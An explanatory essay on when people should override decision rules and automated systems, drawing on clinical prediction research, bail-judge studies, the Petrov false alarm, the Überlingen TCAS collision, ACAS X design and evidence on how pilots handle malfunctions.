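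Kahneman and Klein call noise the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's result. That seems a little too strong, because a simple formula also leaves out any mistaken theory a judge applies consistently to unusual combinations of symptoms. Under either explanation, judges do worse when they depart from their own general policy.

The one published exception Dawes knew of was a study of 43 bank loan officers who predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers predicted correctly for 74 per cent of the firms, and models built to imitate them did so for 72 per cent. When Goldberg rescaled the data, the models did better than the officers. Predictions based on the ratio of each firm's assets to its liabilities alone were correct for 80 per cent.

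### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best argument for letting people overrule a formula. Suppose a formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Somebody who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The formula has no variable for broken legs, because they are too rare to appear in the data. Likewise, a dispatcher who hears that a bridge has closed should overrule a formula that doesn't account for the closure.

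In a *broken-leg case*, a person knows a decisive fact that the rule does not use. Dawes claims only that experts have never beaten formulas when both use the same recorded information, so his claim does not cover these cases. No formula can include every such fact, and the studies that Meehl and Dawes relied on provide little evidence of how often they arise.

People too readily treat a new fact as a "broken leg" that justifies overriding the formula. The formula gives a 90 per cent chance that the professor will go out, so a new fact justifies predicting that he will stay at home only if it is more than nine times as likely when he stays in as when he goes out. A leg in plaster easily meets this test. If he looked tired at lunch, and that is twice as likely on days when he stays in, the chance that he goes out falls from 90 to 82 per cent, and the formula's prediction is still more likely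 to be right. For this reason, Meehl thought that clinicians should very rarely depart from the formula.

### Whether people who may override a rule gain by it

The most careful evidence comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies these decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges there see two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new arrest, along with a recommendation they can reject. The law lets them consider only these two risks.

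Good and bad overrides can't simply be counted, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues relied on the nearly random assignment of defendants to judges. Lenient judges release people whom strict ones would jail, and what those people do after release helps to show how risky they are. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who releases 80 defendants in 100 must do better than the algorithm would if it released the 80 with the lowest scores. Otherwise, judges who simply preferred to release more people would look less skilled.

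The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage probably came from information outside the risk scores. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. Years of experience did not distinguish the two groups, so a court couldn't have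 identified the better judges by seniority.

These estimates depend on extrapolating from the lenient judges. Without extrapolation, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether the jailed defendants would all have behaved well or all badly. Several methods of extrapolation gave similar answers, however. The study, which Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, is good evidence that the right to override can do harm on average even though a few people use it well.

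A judge's agreement with an algorithm is weak evidence that the judge has checked it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even though the predictions of risk did not. One possible reason is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame if the defendant offends again. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow advice to jail high-risk defendants, with little change in misconduct.

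Child welfare offers a more favourable case for overrides. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible abuse see a score that predicts whether the child will later enter care. For a time, a software fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were more likely to reject a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had shown them the correct one. They could check the score against the family's records and what the caller said. The study shows that people can catch some machine errors, but it doesn't measure the full effect of their overrides, because it doesn't establish what would have happened to every child under the opposite decision.

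### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, and the psychologist Gary Klein spent much of his studying fire commanders who make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree when they wrote a paper together, but mostly agreed. Both accept that intuition is the recognition of a familiar pattern. They also agree that it can be trusted when the environment is regular enough to give reliable signs of what is happening or about to happen, and when people have had enough opportunity to learn those signs through long practice and rapid, clear feedback.

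Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them identified signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any public sign that a share will rise should already have raised its price. Bail judges have trouble with the second, because they never find out what the people they jailed would have done if released.

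Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he infected them because he did not wash his hands in between.

The conditions apply to tasks, not whole professions. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and an experienced fire commander may never have seen a fire in a skyscraper whose structure has lost its heat shielding. Confidence is a poor guide to which kind of task a person is facing, since a mistaken intuition feels much like a sound one. Klein thinks real experts can often tell when a situation is abnormal. A broken-leg case requires that skill, but a person who notices that something is wrong may still not know what to do instead.

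### The override test

Whether letting a person override the rule reduces errors depends on three quantities: the share of cases in which the rule is wrong (*r*), the probability that the person corrects it when it is wrong (*s*), and the probability that the person overrides it when it is right (*f*, the rate of *false overrides*).

Without the person, the share of wrong decisions is *r*. With the person, it is

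*r*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *r*)*f*

The first term covers the machine's errors that the person fails to correct, and the second covers the new errors the person makes. If all errors do equal harm, overrides help only if

*r* × *s* > (1 − *r*) × *f*

If the rule is wrong in 5 per cent of 10,000 cases, it makes 500 errors, and a person who corrects 60 per cent of them corrects 300. The rule is right in the other 9,500 cases, so overrides reduce total errors only if the person spoils fewer than 300 of those, keeping *f* below about 3.2 per cent. If the rule is wrong in only 0.5 per cent of cases, the same person corrects 30 of its 50 errors, and *f* must stay below about 0.3 per cent.

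A person with a false override rate of 3 per cent therefore helps slightly in the first case, correcting 300 errors and making 285. With the better rule, the same person corrects 30 errors and makes about 298, which results in more than six times as many wrong decisions as the rule would have made alone. The person's judgement is the same in both cases, but the better rule makes far fewer errors to correct and gives slightly more correct answers that the person can wrongly override.

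Rearranging the inequality gives *s* ÷ *f* > (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*. The left side is how many times as often the person objects when the machine is wrong as when it is right. It has to exceed 19 for the first rule and 199 for the second. This is the same calculation as for the professor and the cinema, where the ratio was nine.

Few people can know whether they meet such a standard. To be 95 per cent confident that *f* is below 0.3 per cent, an employer would need to see about 1,000 cases in which the machine was right and the person never overrode it. A more accurate machine also gives the operator fewer errors to learn from. An operator who makes 20 decisions a day sees one machine error a day on average with the first rule, and one every ten days with the second. This makes Kahneman and Klein's second condition harder to satisfy, just when the operator needs to be more selective.

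The value of *s* is also unlikely to stay at 60 per cent as the machine improves. If engineers fix the errors that people used to notice, the remaining ones will be harder to spot. If they fix subtle errors and leave gross blunders caused by missing facts, people may catch a larger share.

In safety work the two kinds of mistake seldom do equal harm. Let *C* be the harm done by leaving a machine error uncorrected and *D* the harm done by a false override. Overrides then help if

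*r* × *s* × *C* > (1 − *r*) × *f* × *D*

If an uncorrected error does 20 times as much harm as a false override, the limit on *f* for the better rule rises from 0.3 per cent to about 6 per cent. An operator who can stop a machine without doing much harm should therefore do so on fairly weak suspicion. If a false override does 10 times as much harm as an uncorrected error, the limit falls to 0.03 per cent. Many machines can either give a false alarm or miss a real danger. A designer should run the test separately for each kind of error, and may well let people add a warning but not cancel one.

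The test has other limits. It counts an override as a correction only if the person's own answer is right. When the rule is wrong, that is guaranteed with two options but not with twenty. The test also leaves out the time that checking takes. Dawes answered a related objection, that some errors are worse than others, by saying that most social decisions involve choosing the best few from a list, for which a good ranking is enough. That works for student admissions, but not for an operator deciding whether to shut down a reactor, because there is no list to rank.

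### Rejecting a rule after seeing it fail

People tend to lose faith in a rule when they see it make a mistake. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors. Dawes knew of no clinician who had been found to do better than the formula. The hospital could have kept the formula and let its staff correct the obvious errors, because people can do that while rarely overruling the formula when it is right.

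Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested this reaction in a 2015 paper and named it *algorithm aversion*. In one of their tasks, people predicted how well business students would do, then chose whether to stake a bonus on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform a person. In a later paper, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by a small amount. A tight limit on adjustments reduces the damage a bad one can do, but it also rules out the large change needed in a broken-leg case.

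This reaction matters to the override test because it can raise *f*, the false override rate. If the rule is wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases, and an operator corrects 60 per cent of its errors with an *f* of 0.2 per cent, then in 10,000 cases the operator corrects 30 errors and makes about 20. If one memorable failure makes the operator more suspicious and *f* rises to 1 per cent, the operator makes about 100 errors. Even correcting every one of the rule's 50 errors would not make up for this.

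### Petrov and the five missiles

The best-known override took place shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received warnings from a new satellite system. The system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and no missiles arrived. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

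Petrov knew several things the system did not use. From his training, he expected an American first strike to involve a huge number of missiles, because a small one would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He knew the system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar also did not confirm the attack, although it could not have detected missiles until some minutes after launch.

The prior probability of an attack, before anyone considers the warning, matters even more than these facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an American attack on a given night was one in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was one in 1,000. If a real attack would certainly set off the alarm, about 99 per cent of alarms would be false, and the odds against a real attack would be 100 to 1. If half of false alarms but only one real attack in twenty would show as few as five missiles,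 the odds after such a warning would be 1,000 to 1.

But tensions were unusually high in the autumn of 1983. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner at the start of the month, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. If those fears were right and the chance of an attack on a given night was one in 1,000, the same calculation gives a 9 per cent chance that the missiles were real. In a BBC interview thirty years later, Petrov put the odds at fifty-fifty.

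On the first set of numbers, about 99 per cent of the system's alarms were false, even though it correctly stayed silent on almost all other nights. The override test has to use this share of false alarms as *r*. With *r* that high, an officer who dismissed every alarm would make fewer mistakes than one who believed every alarm. The decision then depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Waiting for radar would have left the Soviet Union minutes less to prepare for five missiles, while passing on a false warning could have contributed to a nuclear war. Engineers could also have written most of what Petrov knew into the system, for example by requiring radar confirmation of any small attack.

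Petrov's success is very weak evidence of how often people in his position would get it right. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5 per cent. People also remember the case because it ended well, and a wrong decision might have left nobody to record it. American officers also correctly dismissed false warnings in 1979, when data from a training exercise appeared on live screens, and in 1980, when a computer chip failed. These cases give some information about *s* but none about *f*, because no real attack ever came, and an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have the same record.

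People misjudged a machine's information in a less celebrated case in July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain acted on their reports. The crew had only a few minutes and believed they were under attack. Anyone who uses Petrov's decision to estimate how well people make such judgements in these conditions should also count this case.

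## Mid-air collision avoidance: when pilots are told to obey the machine

Petrov and the captain of the Vincennes could weigh a machine's information against everything else they knew, but airline pilots have much less freedom when two aircraft are about to collide. International rules require them to follow the advice of the onboard Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. Regulators adopted this rule after a collision over southern Germany in which one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

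### How TCAS chooses an advisory

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that answers queries with the aircraft's identity and altitude. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, works out each one's distance from the time its reply takes, and tracks how fast that distance is shrinking. It then calculates:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft that are 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots would close the gap in 10/900 of an hour, or 40 seconds. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a *traffic advisory* ("traffic, traffic") when this time falls below 48 seconds. It issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb", when the time falls below 35 seconds and the aircraft also look likely to pass too close vertically. At 900 knots, these times correspond to 12 and 8.75 miles. Dividing distance by closing speed works badly for aircraft that are drifting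 together slowly. If they are a mile apart and closing at 20 knots, the result is three minutes, but a turn by either pilot could cut that to seconds. TCAS therefore also reacts to a short distance, whatever the closing speed.

A traffic advisory only prepares the crew. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains that pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet, because the display is imprecise and the other crew would not know what manoeuvre they were making. A resolution advisory concerns only climbing or descending, not turning. TCAS picks the direction that should leave more vertical distance between the aircraft, if possible without making them cross each other's altitude. It transmits its choice to the other aircraft, whose TCAS then selects the opposite direction. If both systems choose the same direction at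 the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number switches.

The designers assumed that a pilot would be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds of the advisory. That is 25 feet a second, so the aircraft moves about 750 feet vertically in the remaining 30 seconds. If both crews obey, the aircraft pass about 1,500 feet apart, or about 750 feet if one stays level. If both move in the same direction at the same rate, the manoeuvre adds no separation.

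### The last minute over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen, on paths that crossed at right angles, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The table is based on *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), which reconstructed what happened from the flight recorders and radar data.

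| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 38 | Begins to descend | | |
| 36 | TCAS: "Climb, climb" | TCAS: "Descend, descend"; the captain obeys | |
| 33 | Copilot: "It says 'climb'"; instructor: "He is guiding us down" | | |
| 29 | | | Repeats the instruction to descend |
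| 22 | | TCAS: "Increase descent" | |
| 13 | | Reports a TCAS descent | Does not hear the report |
| 8 | TCAS: "Increase climb" | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people died. Six seconds after the first "climb" command, the pilot flying the Tupolev had pulled back on the controls enough to stop the descent from getting steeper. Three seconds later, while the controller was repeating his instruction to descend, the pilot pushed the nose down again. The controller then said that the Boeing was at two o'clock and 36,000 feet, but it was at ten o'clock and had already left that altitude. His radar picture refreshed only every twelve seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

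The BFU concluded that the two aircraft would have passed at a safe distance if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. It also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Once both were descending, "the outcome was left to chance", according to the BFU.

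TCAS could reverse an advisory when a crew manoeuvred against it, but the version on these aircraft would do so only after one aircraft had crossed the other's altitude by at least 100 feet. The aircraft were descending almost together, so they never met this condition. Analysts at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter with a modification to TCAS that engineers had developed before the accident. In the simulation, the Boeing's advisory changed from "descend" to "climb", which would have left enough room between the aircraft if the crew had obeyed. TCAS version 7.1 later introduced an improved form of this reversal.

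### Causes, and a new order of authority

The BFU's investigators named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS advisory. The investigators traced both to failures by organisations.

The controller was working alone at two screens with two radio frequencies because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated on quiet nights for years. Maintenance on the computer system had switched off a visual alarm that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he didn't know it was off. The main telephone lines were also down, so a controller in Karlsruhe who had received an alarm tried eleven times to call Zurich without success. Meanwhile, a delayed Airbus needed guidance to another airport, and a fault in the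 backup telephone delayed that work. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) criticises the BFU for saying too little about the risk assessment that should have come before such maintenance.

The Tupolev's manual gave its crew contradictory guidance. One passage called air traffic control the most important means of avoiding collisions and described TCAS as an additional instrument, while another prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup", which could mean either a last resort or something less important than the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets world standards, told pilots in its procedures that nothing should stop them from using their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The BFU objected that a pilot at this stage has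 no better basis for a decision than TCAS.

Russia disagreed with part of this analysis in a statement that the BFU published with the report. It argued that the Tupolev's crew could not have followed TCAS because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them there was traffic above. This may explain why they did not change their minds later, but not why they ignored the first "climb", which came about two seconds after they began to descend. Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision because they could hear the controller telling the Tupolev to descend. But to use that information, the Boeing's captain would have had to abandon his own advisory and guess that the other crew would keep ignoring theirs, and if he guessed wrong, both aircraft might have climbed.

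The same conflict had arisen in Japan seventeen months earlier. In January 2001 a controller mistakenly told a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 to descend, while TCAS advised its captain to climb. The captain descended, but so did a Japan Airlines DC-10 that was following its own TCAS advisory. In daylight, the 747's captain saw the DC-10 in time to avoid a collision by diving under it, though the dive injured about 100 people on board. The BFU found that neither crew at Überlingen could have avoided the other aircraft by eye, in the dark and at a closing speed of more than 700 knots.

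Three months after Überlingen, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever a controller said before, during or after them, and ICAO did. Under the present rule, as OPSGROUP summarises it, a pilot must follow the advisory unless a greater danger threatens the aircraft, such as high ground or a stall. The rule therefore gives the machine priority over the controller, but lets the pilot override it because of dangers outside the data TCAS uses.

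### A table worked out in advance

TCAS uses rules that engineers wrote by hand and revised over decades. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a large table that a computer calculates before any flight. For each combination of relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, time to closest approach and current advisory, the table gives the expected penalty for each possible next advisory. In flight, the system estimates which combination applies and looks up the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

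Engineers first assign costs to outcomes, with a near collision costing far more than an unnecessary alert. They also need a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, since a pilot may level off or keep climbing at any moment. The computer then uses *dynamic programming*, which starts at the closest approach and works backwards one step at a time:

cost of an advisory now = its immediate cost + Σ (probability of each next situation) × (lowest achievable cost from that situation)

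Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 1. The other aircraft has a 10 per cent chance of continuing its climb and will otherwise level off harmlessly. If the system waits one second and then alerts only if the aircraft is still climbing, the collision risk in that case is 3 in 10,000, and the expected penalty is 1 + 3 = 4. The overall expected penalty of waiting is therefore 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. An immediate alert carries a penalty of 1 whatever the other aircraft does. It reduces the collision risk to 1 in 10,000 if the aircraft continues, which adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, making 1.1 in total. The system should therefore wait. If the chance that the aircraft continues is 50 per cent, the expected penalty is 2 for waiting and 1.5 for alerting, so the system should alert at once.

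As with the exact solvers used for route planning, the answer is best only for the problem the engineers specified, including the penalties they set and their model of pilots. Aircraft collide too rarely to compare the systems on real accidents, so engineers simulate millions of encounters based on patterns in radar recordings. In 2012 Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which developed the method, reported that in such simulations it led to fewer near collisions than TCAS and alerted pilots less often.

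Simulations can miss a rare combination of circumstances, so other researchers tried to prove when the advice was safe. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues modelled the two aircraft with equations of motion and used a theorem-proving program to establish the conditions under which a pilot who followed an advisory could not come dangerously close to the other aircraft. They then checked a version of ACAS X that was still in development and found cases where its advisory did not meet these conditions. Some of these cases are not faults, because the system can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later, but the comparison showed the developers which entries to examine.

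The full table for drones takes up a lot of memory, so engineers trained neural networks to imitate it. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that some of these networks met certain safety requirements for every input in a given range. They also found specific inputs for which other networks did not.

All these proofs depend on assumptions. Jeannin's team assumed that the other aircraft would keep to a simple path and that the pilot would respond to the advisory within a set time and with at least a certain force, but pilots often don't respond that way.

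### How often pilots obey

The largest measurement comes from EUROCONTROL's radar recordings of the busiest part of European airspace, which covered nine million flight hours over twelve months (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022). Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* reports that pilots followed only 38 per cent of resolution advisories, and either did not follow or flew opposite to 58 per cent. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal from the international pilots' and controllers' federations (IFALPA and IFATCA), puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34 per cent.

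These figures depend on when the response is measured. Twelve seconds after the advisory, compliance was much better, but pilots still did not follow almost a third of advisories correctly. According to FlightGlobal, compliance with "climb" and "descend" advisories never exceeded 30 per cent, however long they lasted, and about half of pilots did not reach the required vertical speed. Up to 22 per cent moved the wrong way.

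Pilots report much better compliance than the radar analysis shows. In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, summarised in EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, they had not followed 15 per cent of advisories and had done the opposite in 6 per cent. Some of the gap is probably due to pilots counting slow or weak responses as compliance when these didn't meet the criteria in the radar analysis. The most common reason for not following an advisory, given in 45 per cent of these cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. This is a poor reason, because the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft and can't tell what the other crew is about to do.

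*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots in a flight simulator complied fully in 68 per cent of runs and, on average, for 96.6 per cent of an advisory's duration. Changing the traffic display made no significant difference, but a training programme improved compliance. Having the aircraft fly advisories automatically led to full compliance in more runs. But it greatly reduced the time spent complying with "crossing climb" advisories, which require the aircraft to climb through the other aircraft's altitude, possibly because pilots found that manoeuvre alarming and took back control. Airbus now offers one function that helps crews fly an advisory and another that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace.

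EUROCONTROL says the radar study can't show directly whether disobedience made flying less safe. None of the disobeyed advisories ended in a collision, but that is little evidence that disobeying is safe, because TCAS warns early and most advisories arise in encounters that would have ended harmlessly anyway. A pilot who ignores one usually sees the other aircraft pass at a comfortable distance and may conclude that ignoring it was good judgement, which is the misleading feedback Kahneman and Klein warned about.

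### Near the ground

TCAS gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, where an instruction to descend could cause a crash and where aircraft near an airport routinely pass close to each other. On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport at night collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, at roughly 300 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) records that all 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died.

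The jet's TCAS worked as designed. It issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but the jet was too low for it to issue a resolution advisory, as AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* explains. Guidance prohibits pilots from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone, as the NTSB (2026) noted at its board meeting, and the crew followed it. The controller never warned the crew about the helicopter, whose radio calls were on a different frequency.

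Below the limit, safety depended on human judgement, which also failed. The helicopter's crew were wearing night-vision goggles and believed they had the jet in sight. They were flying above their route's maximum altitude, and they had missed part of an instruction to pass behind the jet because a transmission was blocked. Their helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system. The NTSB also blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. Only a few hundred feet of altitude separated the traffic, so an ordinary error by one crew could cause a collision.

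The board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Blames ‘Systemic Failures’ For Deadly D.C. Collision*. In some of them, it asks the FAA to redesign helicopter routes and keep them vertically separated from the paths of arriving and departing aircraft. FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* puts at the top of the list equipment that receives and displays the positions other aircraft broadcast, since many aircraft can only broadcast their own. The board also wants upgrades to existing TCAS equipment, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) from ALPA, the pilots' union.

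The investigators also simulated the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X for rotorcraft that is still in development. NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) reports that it cut the risk of a near collision by more than half, without changing the altitude at which the jet's resolution advisories stop. The helicopter would have received advice that the jet could not. The system's benefit in service would depend on helicopter crews following its advice better than the airline pilots in EUROCONTROL's study followed theirs.

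### Why obedience is reasonable here

Pilots have about 35 seconds, and the designers allow them five seconds to respond. That is too little time to check the machine's calculations or consult a controller, whose radar picture may be several seconds old. The Tupolev's crew spent part of this time discussing which instruction to follow.

The specification is also narrow. TCAS only has to choose a direction and a vertical speed, and it directly measures most of what matters to that choice. Pilots can quickly recognise the main factors it omits, such as high ground and the aircraft's ability to climb, and the rule makes an exception for these factors. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, but then it issues no advisory, so the rule doesn't stop the crew from acting on what they see.

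Coordination is another reason to obey. The override test counts one person's corrections and mistakes, but here each crew's decision also affects whether the other's is safe. A pilot who is right that descending would normally avoid the other aircraft can still cause a collision, because the other crew's advice assumes the pilot will climb. If each crew independently obeyed 90 per cent of the time, both would obey in only 81 per cent of the encounters where both received an advisory. A pilot would need to know the other crew's intentions, as well as their aircraft's position, to improve on the shared plan.

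Airlines in the United States have had to carry TCAS since 1993, so engineers have had decades of recorded encounters to help them find and correct its errors, including its failure to reverse an advisory at Überlingen. Following an unnecessary advisory usually means changing altitude by a few hundred feet and calling the controller, while ignoring a necessary one can kill everyone on both aircraft. Obedience is therefore sensible even though most advisories turn out to be unnecessary. These reasons apply only when the system issues a resolution advisory, and the jet's crew did not have one at 300 feet over the Potomac.

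## Airline pilots and equipment failures: the evidence for human versatility

TCAS can give good advice because engineers were able to describe a mid-air conflict in advance. Equipment failures are harder to describe because an airliner's many parts can fail alone or together, and a crew may face a combination that no engineer thought of and no procedure covers. If human versatility is ever a good reason to keep people in charge where mistakes can be fatal, the evidence should be strongest in how crews handle these failures.

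### The accidents that pilots prevent

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), argues that accident statistics cover only half of pilots' safety record. Investigators study each accident in detail, but hardly anyone collects data on the flights where a pilot noticed a problem and dealt with it. Because investigators find human error in up to 80 per cent of aviation accidents, some designers conclude that aircraft would be safer without pilots. Uber, which was planning a fleet of air taxis, argued in 2016 that the way to the safest operation was full autonomy as soon as possible.

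They compare this with a wartime plan to put armour on bombers where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the armour belonged where there were no holes, because aircraft hit in those places had not come back. In civil aviation, the missing data are the malfunctions that crews handle successfully. A US working group of regulators and industry found that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of flights, and in most cases they recover seamlessly.

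However, recording what pilots do is not enough to identify the successes. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4 per cent of flights kept fully to the published height and path of their arrival route. Some pilots were probably avoiding storms, but nobody knows how many of the deviations were sensible.

In a 2019 talk, Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, put rough numbers on the argument. Between 2007 and 2016 the world's jets made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents, or one accident for about 629,000 flights. If 80 per cent of the accidents involved human error, there were 310 of those. If crews managed a malfunction on 20 per cent of the other flights, they did so 48.8 million times. In general:

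interventions per accident involving human error = flights per accident × share of flights with a malfunction ÷ share of accidents involving human error

which gives 629,000 × 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or about 157,000.

Pilots' unions have publicized this figure. In ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), a NASA team presents it as a "thought exercise" and concludes that "pilots cause safety every day". *Understanding what goes well to deliver flight safety*, from the British union BALPA, treats it as a NASA estimate and suggests the true rate is far higher, because the calculation covers only malfunctions.

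### What the 157,000 figure leaves out

The calculation includes every malfunction that a crew managed, but it includes a crew's errors only when they contributed to an accident. Observers on ordinary flights also record many pilot errors that have no consequences. Counting all the errors, or only the interventions that prevented an accident, would lower the ratio.

The same numbers could be used to argue, wrongly, that flights are 16 times as dangerous when pilots intervene. Dividing the 48.8 million flights with an intervention by 310 accidents gives one accident in about 157,000 flights, while dividing the 195 million flights without an intervention by the other 78 accidents gives one in 2.5 million. This comparison is invalid partly because the calculation doesn't show that the 310 accidents happened on flights with a malfunction.

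Most malfunctions are also minor. If every malfunction would have caused an accident without the crew, crews would be preventing an accident on one flight in five. Nobody has measured what share is that dangerous, but the table shows how much the comparison depends on it. The last column gives the proportion of these dangerous malfunctions that an automated replacement would have to handle to cause no more accidents than the crews did. The calculation favors the replacement by assuming that it would avoid all 310 accidents involving human error and make no new kinds of mistake.

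| Malfunctions that would cause an accident without a crew | Accidents prevented, 2007–2016 | Prevented per accident involving human error | Success rate the replacement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 | 99.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 16 | 93.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 488 | 1.6 | 36% |

In all three rows pilots prevent more accidents than they contribute to, so Holbrook's objection to the accident statistics is sound. But the standard a machine would have to meet ranges from very hard in the first row to easy in the last. A regulator choosing between pilots and a machine needs to know which row is closest to the truth and which malfunctions a machine could handle. Designers have already automated some of a pilot's emergency work. Since 2020 the FAA has certified a Garmin system that can choose an airport and land certain small aircraft if the pilot falls ill. However, the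 system relies on the aircraft still working.

### Eighteen crews in a simulator

NASA and the FAA tried to measure the pilots' contribution directly. They recruited 36 pilots from five airlines, paired them into 18 crews, and had them fly from Denver towards Albuquerque in a Boeing 737-800 simulator with realistic motion, weather and air traffic control. They compared three arrangements. In the first, both pilots were on duty. In the second, the captain began the flight resting, cut off from the sights and sounds of the cockpit, and took up his duties two minutes after the first officer called him. In the third, one pilot flew alone. Crews faced six kinds of failure, and each occurred in six runs per arrangement.

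Etherington, Kramer and colleagues describe one of the hardest failures in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*. Both generators stopped at 36,000 feet, and the auxiliary generator was already out of order. The battery could run one set of flight instruments for at least 30 minutes. The autopilot, automatic throttle, weather radar and landing lights no longer worked, so one pilot had to fly by hand in bad weather and land at night.

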